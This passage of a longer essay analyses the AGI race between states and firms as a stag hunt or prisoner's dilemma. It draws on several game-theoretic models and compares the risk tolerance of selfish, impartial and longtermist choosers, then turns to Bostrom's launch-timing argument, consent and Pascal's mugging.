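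In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting whichever animal they expect the other to hunt. Hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. Both hunters prefer the stag, but each has to trust the other to help.

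Abraham and colleagues show how a worse catastrophe can turn an AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag-hunt-type game. In their model, two countries each choose a slower or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to finish first, while a slower country finishes ahead of a faster one with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a catastrophe loss of c.

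If both countries are holding back, one that accelerates alone raises its expected payoff from the race by (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, and x is the chance that a slower country beats a faster one. It also brings the loss c on both countries, so restraint is stable when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80, or 24, and restraint is stable when c exceeds 24.

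| A country's expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the slower pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It stays slow while the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, a country does best to stay slow if its rival does, and both prefer staying slow together to racing. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 24 in both columns. The harm from catastrophe cancels in that case, as it does in Tan's model, because the country suffers it either way.

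In this model, one of the two countries always develops AGI, so restraint in the stable outcome only means developing it more slowly. The model assigns no catastrophe cost to the slower pace, so c measures only the additional danger from haste. A government that thought AGI was dangerous at any speed could not rely on this result.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. A country may then stay slow because its rival would punish acceleration by accelerating permanently. This threat works while AGI seems distant. Suppose c is 10 and each round without AGI brings a country 5 if both stay slow, 3 if both accelerate, and 6 if it accelerates alone. Under their formula, restraint is stable only while the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below about 45%. Above that, a country that cheats is too likely to win before its rival can respond.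 An agreement could therefore hold for years and then fail as AGI gets close.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China. In the one-round version, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play, decisive new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse in the model. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

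### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate the point at which fear of catastrophe outweighs fear of defeat. They again express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win, and only a winner that raced faces the 15% risk of losing control. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable, and a lower σ makes a lead in capability or speed more decisive.

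The first row of the table is for equal rivals, a winner who takes everything, and a σ of 0.1. Each of the other rows changes one assumption and is calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

| Assumptions | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which a state should pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
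| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between 1.6 and 8.9 in the first row, the race resembles a stag hunt, and each state should pause if it trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, both pause without needing trust, because each would pause even if its rival kept racing.

A state can rationally pause alone in this model because pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. The state still has an 18% chance of beating its racing rival, and if it wins, it deploys safely. If loss of control is terrible enough, the lower risk is worth the lower chance of winning. Tan's follower can't reduce the risk this way, because in Tan's basic model the risk is the same whoever deploys.

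Very few states are likely to meet the higher threshold, a cost of 8.9. If loss of control means extinction, and extinction is valued at zero, a state would have to value life under a rival about 90% as much as hegemony to meet it. For the lower threshold, the figure is about 61%. The leader who rates subordination at 11 and hegemony at 110 is far below both, at 10%. In this model, that leader would not keep even a mutual pause, because a pause only postpones a contest that one side eventually wins, and the leader dreads losing.

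A mutual pause is harder to sustain when the rivals are unequal. Suppose that one state would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same speed. A mutual pause then becomes stable only at costs above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals. At costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state should pause even if the weaker one races, but the weaker one should race even if the stronger one pauses, because speed is its best chance of catching up.

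Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more worried about the harm AI could do. They cite the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Tan observes that competition between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. Neither observation shows what a government would give up to win, because states that had grown more worried but did not trust each other would behave much like states that had not grown worried.

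### If nobody has to build it

The models of Abraham and of Roussel always produce a winner. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. If both sides pause, nothing changes and each gets zero. Building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when the risk p exceeds the break-even level, W/(W + D). The race is a stag hunt when the risk is above that level and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below.

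In the post's example, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the break-even risk is 10%. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that two racing sides have equal chances. At a 5% risk, building against a paused rival is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, so each side wants to break an agreement to pause. At a 20% risk, it is worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so neither does. But if the other side builds, joining the race is worth −1.8 and staying out is worth −2.6, so each side still races if it expects the other to.

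The break-even risk does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a side whose rival has paused cannot lose to it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this against Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless doom is very likely. However bad defeat would be, it cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make cooperation much harder to achieve, because trusting the wrong rival does more harm. Ash's worry about secret projects remains a serious objection to any agreement that the parties cannot verify.

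Other writers reached the same view earlier. Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma" and argue that states which put their own survival first should prefer cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the usual case for racing is structured as a prisoner's dilemma, but object that the case leaves out the harm racing does to the racer. An essay in TIME adds that the people in the race may face different payoffs from everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft matters a lot to investors in either company but may matter little to most people.

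Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, while the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with the safe level, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

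In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high risk can stop the race because the leading firm controls the frontier. If it pauses while ahead, the danger immediately stops growing, and the firm keeps earning profits until its rival catches up. The states in Tan's model can't profit from waiting in this way, because the first deployment ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy undermines restraint, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

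### Why the models disagree

With Tan's own numbers, the states face a stag hunt if they can leave AGI undeployed. Let D be 10, the risk 50%, the cost 1 and the follower's share zero, and suppose that if both states try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. With a prize of 5, the leader gets −3.5 and the follower −5, while each gets zero if both wait. Each state therefore does best to wait if its rival waits, but to deploy if its rival is about to deploy.

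| Value of the prize (W) | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival deploys | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Wait | Wait | No reason to race |
| 2 to 12 | Wait | Deploy | Stag hunt |
| 12 to 22 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |

Above 22, both states would do better on average by racing than by waiting. The suicide region, from 2 to 12, is exactly the range in which the race is a stag hunt. Tan is right that the size of the disaster is irrelevant to whether a state should lead or follow once somebody is going to deploy. But it can be decisive, as in the stag-hunt argument, when a state is choosing whether to deploy if its rival won't.

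Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas a state already in a race has to treat its opponent's acceleration as given. The fairness of this reply depends on whether the opponent can still stop. Companies and governments can cancel projects that are under way, so a race in progress does not by itself prove that someone will deploy the AI.

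A better defence of Tan's assumption is that the prize may grow. Suppose both states expect its value to pass 12, at which point deploying becomes profitable even if the rival is waiting. Just below 12, a state that deploys first loses almost nothing, while one that deploys second loses 5. Each therefore wants to deploy slightly before its rival. If each expects the other to reason the same way, both move their deployment earlier, back to the point where the prize is worth only 2 and the first to deploy also expects to lose 5. A state may therefore deploy now because it fears its rival will deploy later, even though both would have preferred to wait.

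This reasoning can fail in several ways. The states may doubt that the prize will ever reach 12, or may be able to make a binding agreement before it does. Safety research may also reduce the risk in the meantime. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe deployment rises with time spent on research, but calculates both thresholds at a single moment with a fixed risk. The thresholds therefore don't show how long two states would wait while their systems became safer, which Tan leaves to later work.

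Reliable monitoring could also remove the pressure to race, at least for a while. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from deployment, the leading state has no reason to hurry and can take time to weigh the danger. Tan warns that the same information could cause panic later, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy supports monitoring during development, while Tan's warning applies when a rival is close to finishing.

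A state with a large enough lead can also reduce the danger by pausing alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates an 80% chance of global catastrophe when two countries race at full speed. If only the leader pauses capability research for 12 months and continues safety work, the chance falls to 29%, close to the 27% for a mutual pause of the same length. If the leader paused alone for any longer, the follower would overtake it, but a mutual pause could last 24 months and reduce the chance to 7%.

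These estimates assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its transition to very advanced AI. If the other country must still go through its own transition, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79%, hardly better than racing. The figures depend on an illustrative scenario, but the contrast shows that a government would need to know whether a successful first AI would protect the world from a dangerous second one.

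### How sure must a state be about its rival?

In a stag hunt, the decision depends on how likely the rival is to build. The leader in the earlier example values peace at 100 and hegemony at 110. We assume that this leader is certain to finish first against a rival that holds back, has an even chance against one that races, and faces the same extinction risk whoever wins. The table shows how likely the rival must be to build before the leader should race too.

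| Extinction risk (p) | If subordination is worth 50 | If subordination is worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race in any case | Race in any case |
| 20% | 33% | 23% |
| 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% |

If the extinction risk is 20%, even a moderate suspicion that the rival will build is enough to justify racing, but at 90% the leader needs to be nearly certain. At that higher risk, racing unnecessarily would probably destroy a peaceful world, while holding back against a determined rival would give up only a small chance of winning and surviving. The danger therefore counts against racing whenever there is a realistic chance that nobody builds. Tan's result, that the danger never counts against racing, is the limiting case where the rival is certain to build.

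The right-hand column also shows that lowering the value of subordination from 50 to 11 reduces how strongly a state must suspect that its rival hasn't stopped before racing is justified. The break-even risk against a paused rival stays at 9%. Ash is right that a terrible defeat strengthens the case for racing under uncertainty, but it doesn't affect the case for a state that is sure its rival has stopped.

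The calculation assumes that the rival's decision doesn't depend on the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which can reverse the advice. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% and subordination is worth 11. If the rival has a 50% chance of building whatever the leader does, racing is worth about 68 and holding back about 54. If the chance is 80% when the leader races but only 20% when the leader holds back, racing is worth about 56 and holding back about 82. Averaging those two chances would give 50% again, but it would leave out the rival's response to the leader, which is what makes holding back better here.

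"They will build it anyway" can mean two things. The rival may be determined to build whatever others do, in which case holding back achieves little. Or the rival will build because it expects everyone else to, which is a reason to give it credible evidence that they won't. Observing its research programme does not show which is true, since a frightened state and an ambitious one could run the same programme.

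### Racing at a loss

Companies may face the same trap as states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the market becomes more fragmented, the firms put more into speed. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm below a critical market size and a negative one above it, but the firms continue to race even then.

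Explaining the result to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's suicide region follows the same logic in a different model. By this logic, a company can race while sincerely believing that everyone, itself included, would be better off without AGI, so its participation is poor evidence that it considers the prize worth the risk.

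Tan thinks voluntary pauses will probably fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a firm that can credibly commit to more safety work leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can benefit. But a firm that promises caution would often profit from secretly going faster, so its competitors may not believe it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint could achieve. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory followed the rule, its rivals would slow only partly, and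 much of the benefit would be lost.

Gan separates two causes of the excessive speed. Each laboratory wants to win the prize, and each ignores the danger to others. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and following the common rule. That share depends on which cause is removed first, because ignoring others' losses makes every private benefit of speed look larger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the full-speed risk is lowered to 25%. These percentages come from assumed inputs, including a contest strong enough to produce the racing speed that Gan started with, so they don't measure the motives of real companies.

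In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Audits could still make development safer at a given speed.

### Does the argument need a vast prize?

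A state that races against a determined rival can accept an enormous risk for a modest prize. In Tan's example, with a prize of 5 and a loss of 100 from disaster, the payoff ratio h, measured from the status quo, is 1.05. If holding back preserved the status quo, the state should refuse any risk above about 5%, even if deployment were free. In the race, it deploys at a 50% risk. In both Tan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a state can race without believing that AGI is worth its dangers, as long as racing is better than letting others race.

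If the rival would hold back, a state that races gives up peace rather than subordination, so a 90% risk of extinction again requires a vast prize, with h above 10. Anyone who defends racing at such a risk even when the rival has verifiably stopped is defending a bid for hegemony.

The results of Abraham and of Roussel fall between these cases. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the temptation to accelerate depends on A − B, the difference in value between finishing first and finishing second. This difference can be large because winning is very good or because losing is very bad, and the model treats the two alike. That is reasonable when somebody is certain to develop AGI, but the formula cannot show whether hope of winning or fear of losing drives a government.

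Tan's proposals for ending the race aim to make losing less frightening and being first less attractive. One is a treaty that guarantees the follower a share of the benefits. At an even split, leading brings no advantage and the preemption threshold becomes infinite. The smallest share that eliminates the suicide region is pD/(I + 2pD), which is 45% for a D of 10 and 49.5% for a D of 100. The split therefore has to be almost even, and the follower has to believe that a victorious rival would honour the treaty even though it could by then ignore it.

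The other proposal is to make states or companies post money that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without independent safety certification. Only the leader would pay, so this cost would not cancel. Tan admits that no state or company could post enough to match the damage from a global catastrophe, and that one expecting total dominance might accept the loss. Tan also doesn't expect a smaller AI disaster to serve as a useful warning unless it leads governments to adopt such measures. A disaster that only made them more afraid would raise D, and a state that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's would then hurry.

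A purely defensive state should welcome a guaranteed share or a verified mutual pause whenever the risk of extinction exceeds its break-even risk against a rival that has stopped. If it refuses, it may doubt that the guarantee would hold, or it may want the prize for its own sake. One can tell which by asking what verification it would accept. A state that rejects all verification, including inspections that would expose its rival more than itself, is probably not racing out of fear.

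## Does the gamble pay when everyone's interests count?

A state considering a race for hegemony normally counts only what will happen to itself, while an impartial chooser gives equal weight to everybody, including the people the hegemon would rule. They can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every probability.

### Moving value or creating it

In a world of two equal states, each has a utility of 1 if neither gambles and 0 if everyone dies. If one becomes the hegemon, it takes most of what the other had, which raises its own utility to 1.8 and lowers the other's to 0.2. A state that is sure of winning has an h of 1.8, so it accepts an extinction risk p of up to 1 − 1/1.8, or 44%. But the two utilities add up to 2 with or without a hegemon. The expected total from racing is therefore 2(1 − p), which is below 2 at any risk above zero, so an impartial chooser refuses.

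At the 44% limit, the winner expects 1.8 × 0.56, or about 1, the same as before. The loser expects 0.11. The winner breaks even only because the other state bears the whole loss. If that winning state had only an even chance of winning, racing would be worth (1 − p)(0.9 + 0.1), or 1 − p, so it would refuse too because this is less than the 1 it already has.

Adding utilities in this way requires a common scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't provide. The utilities have to measure something comparable between people, such as welfare. If they measured resources instead, the transfer itself could reduce total welfare, because the loser would miss each unit more than the winner enjoyed it. For example, if welfare were the square root of resources, total welfare would fall from 2 to 1.79 even with no risk of extinction.

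An impartial chooser would accept the gamble only if the total value after a successful race exceeded 2/(1 − p), which requires AI to create more than 2p/(1 − p) in new value. That threshold is 0.22 at a 10% risk of extinction, 2 at 50% and 18 at 90%. At even odds of extinction, success must therefore more than double the world's total value. The next table assumes that the winner takes 90% of the total.

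| Total after success | Winner's utility | Loser's utility | Highest risk a sure winner accepts | Highest risk an impartial chooser accepts | Highest risk the loser accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 44% | 0% | None |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 72% | 50% | None |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 94% | 90% | 50% |

In the first two rows, the loser would reject hegemony even if it carried no risk. In the last row, everyone gains so much that the winner and the impartial chooser nearly agree. A state can therefore defend a dangerous race on impartial grounds only if it shows that the technology would make the whole world many times richer.

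It would also have to show that the new value depends on racing. If the two states could build the same AI together, later and at a 10% risk of extinction, the expected total would be 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. A race that also produced a total of 4 if it avoided extinction would be worse at any risk above 10%.

### Tan's social planner

Tan compares the race to deploy AGI with the choice of a benevolent planner who acts for both states. The planner adds the leader's payoff to the follower's, which gives

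(1 − p)W − 2pD − I,

where W is the gain from success, D is each state's loss from a disaster, and I is the cost of deployment. The follower's share of the prize drops out, because whatever the follower receives the leader gives up. The planner deploys only if W exceeds (I + 2pD)/(1 − p).

The loss D appears twice because a single disaster would ruin two states. A leader that counts only its own loss will deploy too early even if it waits until it expects to gain. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk, a deployment cost of 1 and a D of 10, the preemption threshold was 2 and the survival threshold 12. The planner's threshold is 22, or 202 if D is 100.

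Giving the follower the 45% share that eliminates the suicide region when D is 10 also closes this gap. It raises both of the leader's thresholds to 22, so a selfish leader would deploy exactly when the planner would. Tan's other remedy is a penalty of 2D for unsafe deployment, twice the loss either state would suffer in a global catastrophe.

The 2 is the number of states in the model. With n states that each lose D, the planner's threshold would be (I + npD)/(1 − p). The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, so a planner who counted everyone equally would put the loss from extinction at roughly five times their combined loss. That planner would also count any benefits to the rest of the world.

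### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. *It's good to create happy people* says the far future could contain around 10⁵² people or more. Bostrom reasoned from numbers of this kind in his essay *Astronomical Waste*. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* summarises his conclusion as the claim that preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up technology, even technology that would greatly lengthen human lives.

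This makes extinction much worse, but it doesn't necessarily lower h, because the survivors of a successful race have descendants too. The effect on h depends on how good the hegemon's future would be compared with the alternative.

Suppose that, if the state holds back, the lives of later generations will have 99 times the total value of present lives, and that success would double the value of present lives. An impartial chooser who counted only present lives would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. The table shows what happens when the chooser also counts later generations.

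| Value of later generations' lives under hegemony, compared with holding back | h for everyone | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good | 0.515 | None |
| Equally good | 1.01 | 1% |
| Twice as good | 2 | 50% |
| Ten times as good | 9.92 | 90% |

If the race only benefits people now alive, counting the future reduces the acceptable risk of extinction from 50% to 1%, but if the race also doubles the value of every later century, the acceptable risk stays at 50%. Someone who cares about the distant future could even accept more risk than someone who doesn't, if they were confident enough that a permanent hegemon would rule well.

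That confidence is hard to justify. A hegemon might prevent wars and later catastrophes, but nobody could remove it if it ruled badly. If it were equally likely to make the future twice as good or worthless, the future would be "equally good" on average and the limit would be 1%. It could also make the future worse than worthless. In the discussion under Bostrom's 2026 paper, one commenter argued that AI that obeyed only the powerful could trap large numbers of people in servitude. Another replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do everything better. The first commenter answered that rulers also want to feel dominant, a motive that better machines wouldn't remove.

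A delay also matters less when the future is long. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, waiting ten years would give up one part in 100 million of that time. That delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in 100 million. So counting future generations gives a strong reason not to race now if holding back means building the technology later and more safely. The reason is much weaker if holding back means giving up the technology forever.

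### If only people now alive count

Many philosophers doubt that we have any duty to bring happy people into existence. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". On such person-affecting views, creating someone who would have a good life is permissible but not required, all else being equal. These views are attractive because if we don't create a person, nobody exists who has missed out. But future lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable, which makes neutrality about creating them harder to defend.

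Unlike his earlier work, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts a person-affecting view. His 97% limit applies only if the alternative is never to launch, so he then considers when to launch. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime.

A year's delay is worthwhile, roughly, if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who die that year, which is 2.5% in the model. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year's delay lowers it to 18%. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, an improvement of 2.5%, so waiting gains almost nothing. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year raises the chance of survival from 50% to 55%, an improvement of 10%, so the delay is worthwhile.

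The delays in the next table are Bostrom's, and the launch thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

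So when safety research makes good progress, people who care only about their own remaining years should accept far less than a 97% risk. The result for moderate progress is fairly stable. In a version with a 3% discount rate, better lives after launch and diminishing returns to extra years, people facing an initial risk of 50% wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a complete system to test. In one scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause at that point lasts 1.3 years. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground or into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban.

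The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. His model assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, so 2.5% die each year. But most deaths among people alive today will come decades from now. At today's actual death rate, the launch threshold for a risk that falls by a tenth each year would be about 6% instead of 19%. The right figure is somewhat higher than 6%, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

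### Replies to Bostrom

In an early comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out some things people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and studied it as one part of a more complicated morality.

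Another commenter called the view "sociopathic" and pointed out that earlier generations could have used it to justify risking humanity's survival for a remote chance of immortality, and that we might not exist if they had. A defender of the person-affecting view answered that falling birth rates and ordinary politics show how little weight people give to distant descendants. Both sides may be partly right, because people can care less about distant descendants than about their parents and still object strongly to extinction.

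Even a modest concern for later generations makes the delay before launch much longer. One commenter recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the extinction risk at launch, by Bostrom's formula, drops from about 19% to 6%.

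The arithmetic also treats some very different gambles as equal. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with long lives for the rest. A commenter argued that almost everyone would find the second horrifying, and that the first is worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

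For a state seeking hegemony, the most important assumption is that everyone gets the longer life. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves this out of his analysis. Suppose the winning state has 4% of the world's people and keeps the treatment for them. Its citizens would live 1,400 more years and everyone else 40, for an average of 94. An impartial chooser who maximised the average would accept up to a 58% risk of extinction. The citizens would accept up to 97%, and the other 96% of humanity would have no reason to accept any risk.

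### Imposing the risk on others

Most of the people at risk in a race for hegemony neither decide whether to take the gamble nor benefit if it succeeds, unlike a surgical patient, who does both. Even in Häggström's example of the taxi at the lifting bridge, the driver asks the passengers first, and all of them would arrive early.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, if the United States raised the risk by one percentage point, it would cause nearly 80 million expected deaths in other countries.

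Drivers impose small risks on strangers without asking, and can defend this because the risk is tiny and most people benefit from the same freedom to travel. A would-be hegemon can't use that defence, because it aims to deny others the power it seeks. Nor could it compensate its victims after an extinction. Customary international law already requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously damage other countries. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, argues for an international obligation to regulate AI and says that nobody can prudently rule out runaway growth in machine intelligence.

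A state could try to win consent by promising to share the gains. In the two-state example, the other state needs at least 1/(1 − p) after a success to accept the risk, which is 2 at even odds of extinction. If AI raises the total to 4, only an equal split is enough for both states. The same is true whenever the total is just large enough for an impartial chooser to accept the gamble. The would-be hegemon then has to give up the extra share that made hegemony attractive, and its promise is no easier to enforce than Tan's treaty.

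In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A national election could not provide this, since one country's voters would be consenting for everyone else. Even a worldwide majority might vote to impose the risk on a minority that expected no benefit, so a vote would also need to include terms for sharing the gains.

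A defender of racing can answer that holding back also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, because some of them would have lived long enough to benefit from an earlier launch. An impartial chooser who only adds up outcomes counts a death from delay the same as a death from the launch. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them, and Bostrom relies on a similar distinction when he separates a deadly lottery from allowing technology to advance. But a government that builds a superintelligence to dominate the world does more than allow technology to advance, so the distinction counts against what it is doing.

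## Is this a case of fanaticism or Pascal's mugging?

Even if everyone had consented to the gamble, someone might distrust the reasoning behind it. If we choose by multiplying values by probabilities, and hegemony is valuable enough, we should race even at a 99% risk of extinction, or at 99.9999%. Accepting any odds for a large enough prize is called fanaticism, and the story of Pascal's mugging shows how badly it can go wrong. How well either label fits the race for hegemony depends mainly on how likely the race is to succeed.

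### Trading a sure thing for any chance

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. It has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

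Wilkinson defines fanaticism using only finite values. It is the thesis that, for any probability ε (epsilon) above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. The zero point is arbitrary, as with the traveller's three cities, so 0 can stand for extinction, v for the survival baseline and V for hegemony.

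Wilkinson writes about moral value, while a state may care only about itself. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) states the thesis in terms of an agent's preferences, so it also covers selfish states. One of his examples is very close to the gamble for hegemony. In it, everyone can either have hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice for certain, or take a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better and otherwise be instantly annihilated. Tarsney expects most people to take the sure thing, however wonderful the alternative.

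If the chance of success is ε = 1 − p, where p is the extinction risk, the simplest condition for racing, h > 1/(1 − p), becomes h > 1/ε. If h has no ceiling, then for any extinction risk short of 100%, some form of hegemony would be valuable enough to meet this condition. That is fanaticism, and the sure thing given up is humanity's survival. But an unlimited h doesn't justify the gamble, because on von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition it just means a willingness to accept any odds.

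A leader whose h has a ceiling isn't fanatical by Wilkinson's definition, because no prize can justify a risk of extinction above 1 − 1/h, with h at its maximum. For consumption in Jones's static economy with a γ of 2, that maximum risk is about 14%. But a leader whose h could reach a million and no further would accept a 99.99% risk of extinction for a prize near that ceiling.

Accepting one gamble therefore doesn't make a leader fanatical. A leader with an h of 3 who races at even odds of extinction would refuse the same prize at a 70% risk, and might refuse every prize at 90%. A fanatical leader could also turn down the race if the hegemony on offer weren't valuable enough. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, and the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that avoiding it also has implausible consequences, but most people find fanaticism hard to accept.

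### The mugger's offer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging after Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, which relies on an infinite reward in heaven. In Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The carets are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

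The threat exposes a problem with a standard rule for assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. A short formula can describe a gigantic number, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An agent that followed this rule would let absurdly unlikely scenarios control all its decisions.

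Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise and uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres, which Pascal values as much as one happy day, or 1 "Util". He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will use them to keep any promise, so he would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 Utils, and the wallet is worth 1. Pascal has an unbounded utility function and no aversion to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

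In the terms used for the race, Pascal's chance of success is 10⁻¹⁶ and his prize is worth 10¹⁸ times what he gives up. A state with the same odds and payoff would race even at an extinction risk of 99.99999999999999%.

### Four extinction risks

The table compares four levels of risk. The last two columns assume that a surviving racer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dominating, and that surviving without dominance is worth nothing.

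| Extinction risk (p) | Chance of hegemony if survivors always dominate | h needed | Chance of hegemony if w = 1/1,000 | h needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.25 | 1 in 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
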